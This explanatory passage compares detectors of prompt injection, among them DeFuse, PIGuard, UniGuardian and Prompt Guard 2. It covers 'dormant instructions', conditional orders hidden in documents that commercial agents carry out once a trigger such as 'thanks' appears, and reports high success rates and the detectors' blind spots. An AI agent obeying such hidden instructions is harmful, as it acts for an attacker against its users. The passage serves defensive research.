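DeFuse addresses dormant instructions. An attacker hides a conditional instruction in a document that an AI agent will read, and the agent carries it out only when the condition is met, for example when the user says "thanks". Szczepaniak and colleagues tested this attack on nine commercial agents, including OpenAI Codex and Claude Code, with 30 trials on each. The dormant instructions succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, while direct instructions succeeded in at most 3%.

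Like PIGuard, DeFuse needs only the text. It is a small classifier trained on 7,844 examples, half of them ordinary emails and half artificial dormant orders. It takes about a millisecond per document on a laptop. In a simulated agent built on a 70B Llama, it cut the success rate of dormant orders from 34.3% to 3.0%, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean material. When the target was 1%, 25.8% of the attacks succeeded, because many clean texts scored close to the maximum and the threshold had to be set very high. Szczepaniak and colleagues warn that they have not hardened DeFuse against an attacker who adapts to it.

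PIGuard detected only 40.5% of dormant instructions in documents at a 1% false-alarm rate. After retraining on examples of them, it detected 89.5%, so the initial shortfall was mostly due to its training data.

UniGuardian would face a more basic difficulty, although this is an inference and not a test result. While an instruction is dormant, the model gives its normal answer, and UniGuardian covers only attacks that have already steered the model. Masking the instruction's words should barely change that answer, so UniGuardian would have almost nothing to measure.

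UniGuardian might do better once the condition is met, because the conversation then contains both the order and its trigger, much like the rule and the "cf" in the maths test. Hiding either could change the answer sharply. For this to work, the defender would have to mask words throughout the conversation, including the document, and hold back any action by the agent until the score was ready. This would take a lot of computation for long documents.

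The published scores don't show which of these detectors is best, because results depend heavily on the test. In Szczepaniak and colleagues' documents, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of dormant orders at 1% false alarms, while PIShield, which reads a model's internal activity, caught 13.4%. PIShield did better in the simulated agent, where 9.7% of attacks succeeded with it in place, compared with 22.7% with Prompt Guard 2. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), the detector LLM Guard caught no attacks at 1% false alarms when the harmless prompts contained attack-like language.

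Ranking the detectors fairly would require testing them all on the same prompts. Szczepaniak and colleagues' comparison does not include UniGuardian, and no other research group appears to have published a test of it.
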